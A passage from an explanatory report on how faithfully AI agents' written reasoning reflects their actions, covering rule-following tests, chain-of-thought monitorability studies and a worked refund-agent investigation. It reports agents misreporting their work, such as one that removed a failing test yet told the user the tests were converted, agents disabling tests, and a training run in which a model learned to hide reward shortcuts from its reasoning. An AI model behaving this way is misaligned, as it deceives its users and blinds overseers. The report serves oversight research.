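- **Pot odds**, the price of staying in, which is the amount to call divided by the pot plus that amount.
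- **The rule**: fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.
- **The decision.**

In one case, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217, but Haiku called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength".

Haiku produced 1,928 readable decisions, and 62.1% matched the reference action. Of the 731 that didn't, 653 had all four lines, so Wang could look for the cause of those errors. He repeated the test with DeepSeek-Reasoner and found 466 such errors.

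| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| The decision broke the rule the agent had just stated | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| The situation was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku broke its stated rule 218 times, and 99.5% of these errors were cautious, meaning it called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare the numbers would err in both directions. When he told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand, it broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. Nearly all the remaining errors were still cautious.

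In these results, an agent's stated decision is an excellent guide to what it did next, but the reasoning written above the decision may not lead to it. Haiku's errors also have a more charitable explanation. The rule came from Wang's prompt, and he describes it as a simplified reference rather than the best possible strategy. A good player might well prefer to call with a mediocre hand. Haiku may have followed its own written judgement of the hand and copied out the rule because the prompt required it. In that case, the remark about "marginal strength" was the real reason, and a reader who looked only at the rule would have missed it.

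*Breaking the Chain* (2026) extends this test by having models fill in a checklist or scoring guide before they decide, then editing an entry and checking whether the decision changes as it should. Stronger instructions made only a small difference to how well models followed the edited version, but access to a tool helped substantially.

### The case for reading the reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is the best-known defence of reading a model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that hint studies had produced low scores partly because their hints were too easy. A model can use a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down.

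METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. For example, one hid the answer in a brainteaser that two colleagues discussed by email. METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. The clues came with mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

METR also used a looser definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamt about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails the usual test because the model gave a false source for the calculation. METR counted it as faithful under the looser definition because the calculation itself is written out.

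In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the answer came from a clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easy clues that models often failed to mention.

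The models mostly ignored the clues unless given an unusual prompt, which may have made them more open. The models are also old by now. But the argument doesn't depend on a particular model. If a task requires written working, that working has to appear somewhere in the text, even if the model gives a false account of its motives. Mouseli and Moayedi's file agents fit this pattern, since they needed to reason to keep track of the locks and their actions followed what they wrote.

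Adopting a user's opinion needs no such working, which may explain why seeing the reasoning helped less in Gema and colleagues' study. They had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether answers had been tailored, with and without access to the reasoning. With the reasoning, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73. That was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than without the reasoning when the preference was in the user's message, and not clearly higher when the preference came from a tool.

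Reasoning can also reveal what a final report leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research group Transluce. In one, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests successfully. Comparing the two statements shows a reader which claim to check. The study also found agents that disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't, so a reader still needs to check the tool calls when the reasoning states a good intention.

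Later work has moved from asking whether reasoning is faithful to measuring how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) calls this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that reading the reasoning has worked well for catching misbehaviour, but warns that changes in training or further scaling could undermine it. There are signs that this has begun. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

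### When training penalises what a model writes

Training can damage this evidence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

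- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, shortcuts continued to appear in the reasoning about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

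By the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading. The main loss was in what an investigator could conclude from finding no mention of a shortcut. That is fairly good evidence that a model took none if it mentions 89% of its shortcuts, but much weaker evidence if it mentions only 64%. Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An investigator may not know whether another model's developer has followed the same policy, and can't find out from the log.

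### Testing the refund agent's reason

Just before it paid the refund, the agent wrote, "The policy check says the order is eligible, so I will issue the refund." This sentence is a lead because it names a tool result that the investigator can find and a cause that the shop can test.

The investigator first confirms that the policy check at step 4 did return "eligible", so the agent did not invent its reason. But the check was for order 5102, which is listed in the same line of the log as an office chair. Although the stated reason is accurate, it doesn't justify a refund for a lamp.

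A reader can also compare the payment with any rule the agent stated. If the agent had written "I must confirm the item first" and then paid without confirming, the error would be in applying the rule, as in Haiku's poker errors. If it never mentioned the rule, the agent may have overlooked it, or the harness may have dropped it from the context. The input to step 5 shows whether the rule was there.

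Next, the shop can edit the reason and replay step 5 in a sandbox. Suppose it gets these results from 20 continuations of each kind:

| What the shop changes | Continuations that pay without asking |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the model writes the call again after its original reasoning | 19 of 20 |
| It replaces the sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length | 18 of 20 |
| It changes "eligible" to "not eligible" in the sentence only | 17 of 20 |
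| It changes "eligible" to "not eligible" in the tool result, and the model reasons afresh | 2 of 20 |

In this invented case, the tool result clearly influenced the payment, but the sentence about it made little difference. An investigator could write in the incident report that the payment depended on the policy check, but not that the agent paid because it had reasoned that the order was eligible. If the agent had paid in only 3 of 20 continuations after the third change, the sentence would have mattered too.

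The third change is harder to interpret because the edited reasoning contradicts a tool result that the model can still read. If the model still pays, it may be relying more on the tool result than on the edited sentence. The shop could make the same edit in both places and compare what the model does. Many providers hide the full reasoning or don't let customers edit it. The shop can then change the tool result, the instructions or the customer's message to find out which of them the payment depended on.

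### Asking the agent afterwards

An agent's answer to "Why did you do that?" is weaker evidence than reasoning it wrote before the call, because the answer comes too late to have influenced the call. Text the model wrote before the payment was at least in its context when it wrote the payment call.

The model also has no separate memory of its decision. It reads the record of the run and writes a plausible continuation, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants looked for plausible causes. The record may not contain the model's earlier reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that the standard software for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 removes the reasoning from earlier turns by default, so an agent built on these models may have to guess at reasons it once wrote down. By the time someone asks for an explanation, the context also contains new information, including that something went wrong.

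Factual questions can mislead too. In three cases where the agent in Okcu and colleagues' maze walked into a wall, the researchers separately asked the model about its surroundings, and it correctly answered that the way was blocked. If the refund agent replies that order 5102 is an office chair, this shows that the model can read that information in the log, but not that the information influenced its action at step 5. Mouseli and Moayedi likewise found that their agents' answers about a lock depended on different parts of the prompt than the agents' actions did.

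Questions are still useful when the investigator can check the answer, such as "Which tool result contains the order number you used?" It is also easy to ask several fresh copies of the run the same question, and if they give different reasons, most of those reasons must be guesses. To test the questioning itself, the shop can edit a copy of the log to show the agent asking the customer to confirm the item, then ask the model why it did so. If the model explains this action, which it never took, as confidently as it explained the payment, its explanation of the payment deserves little weight.
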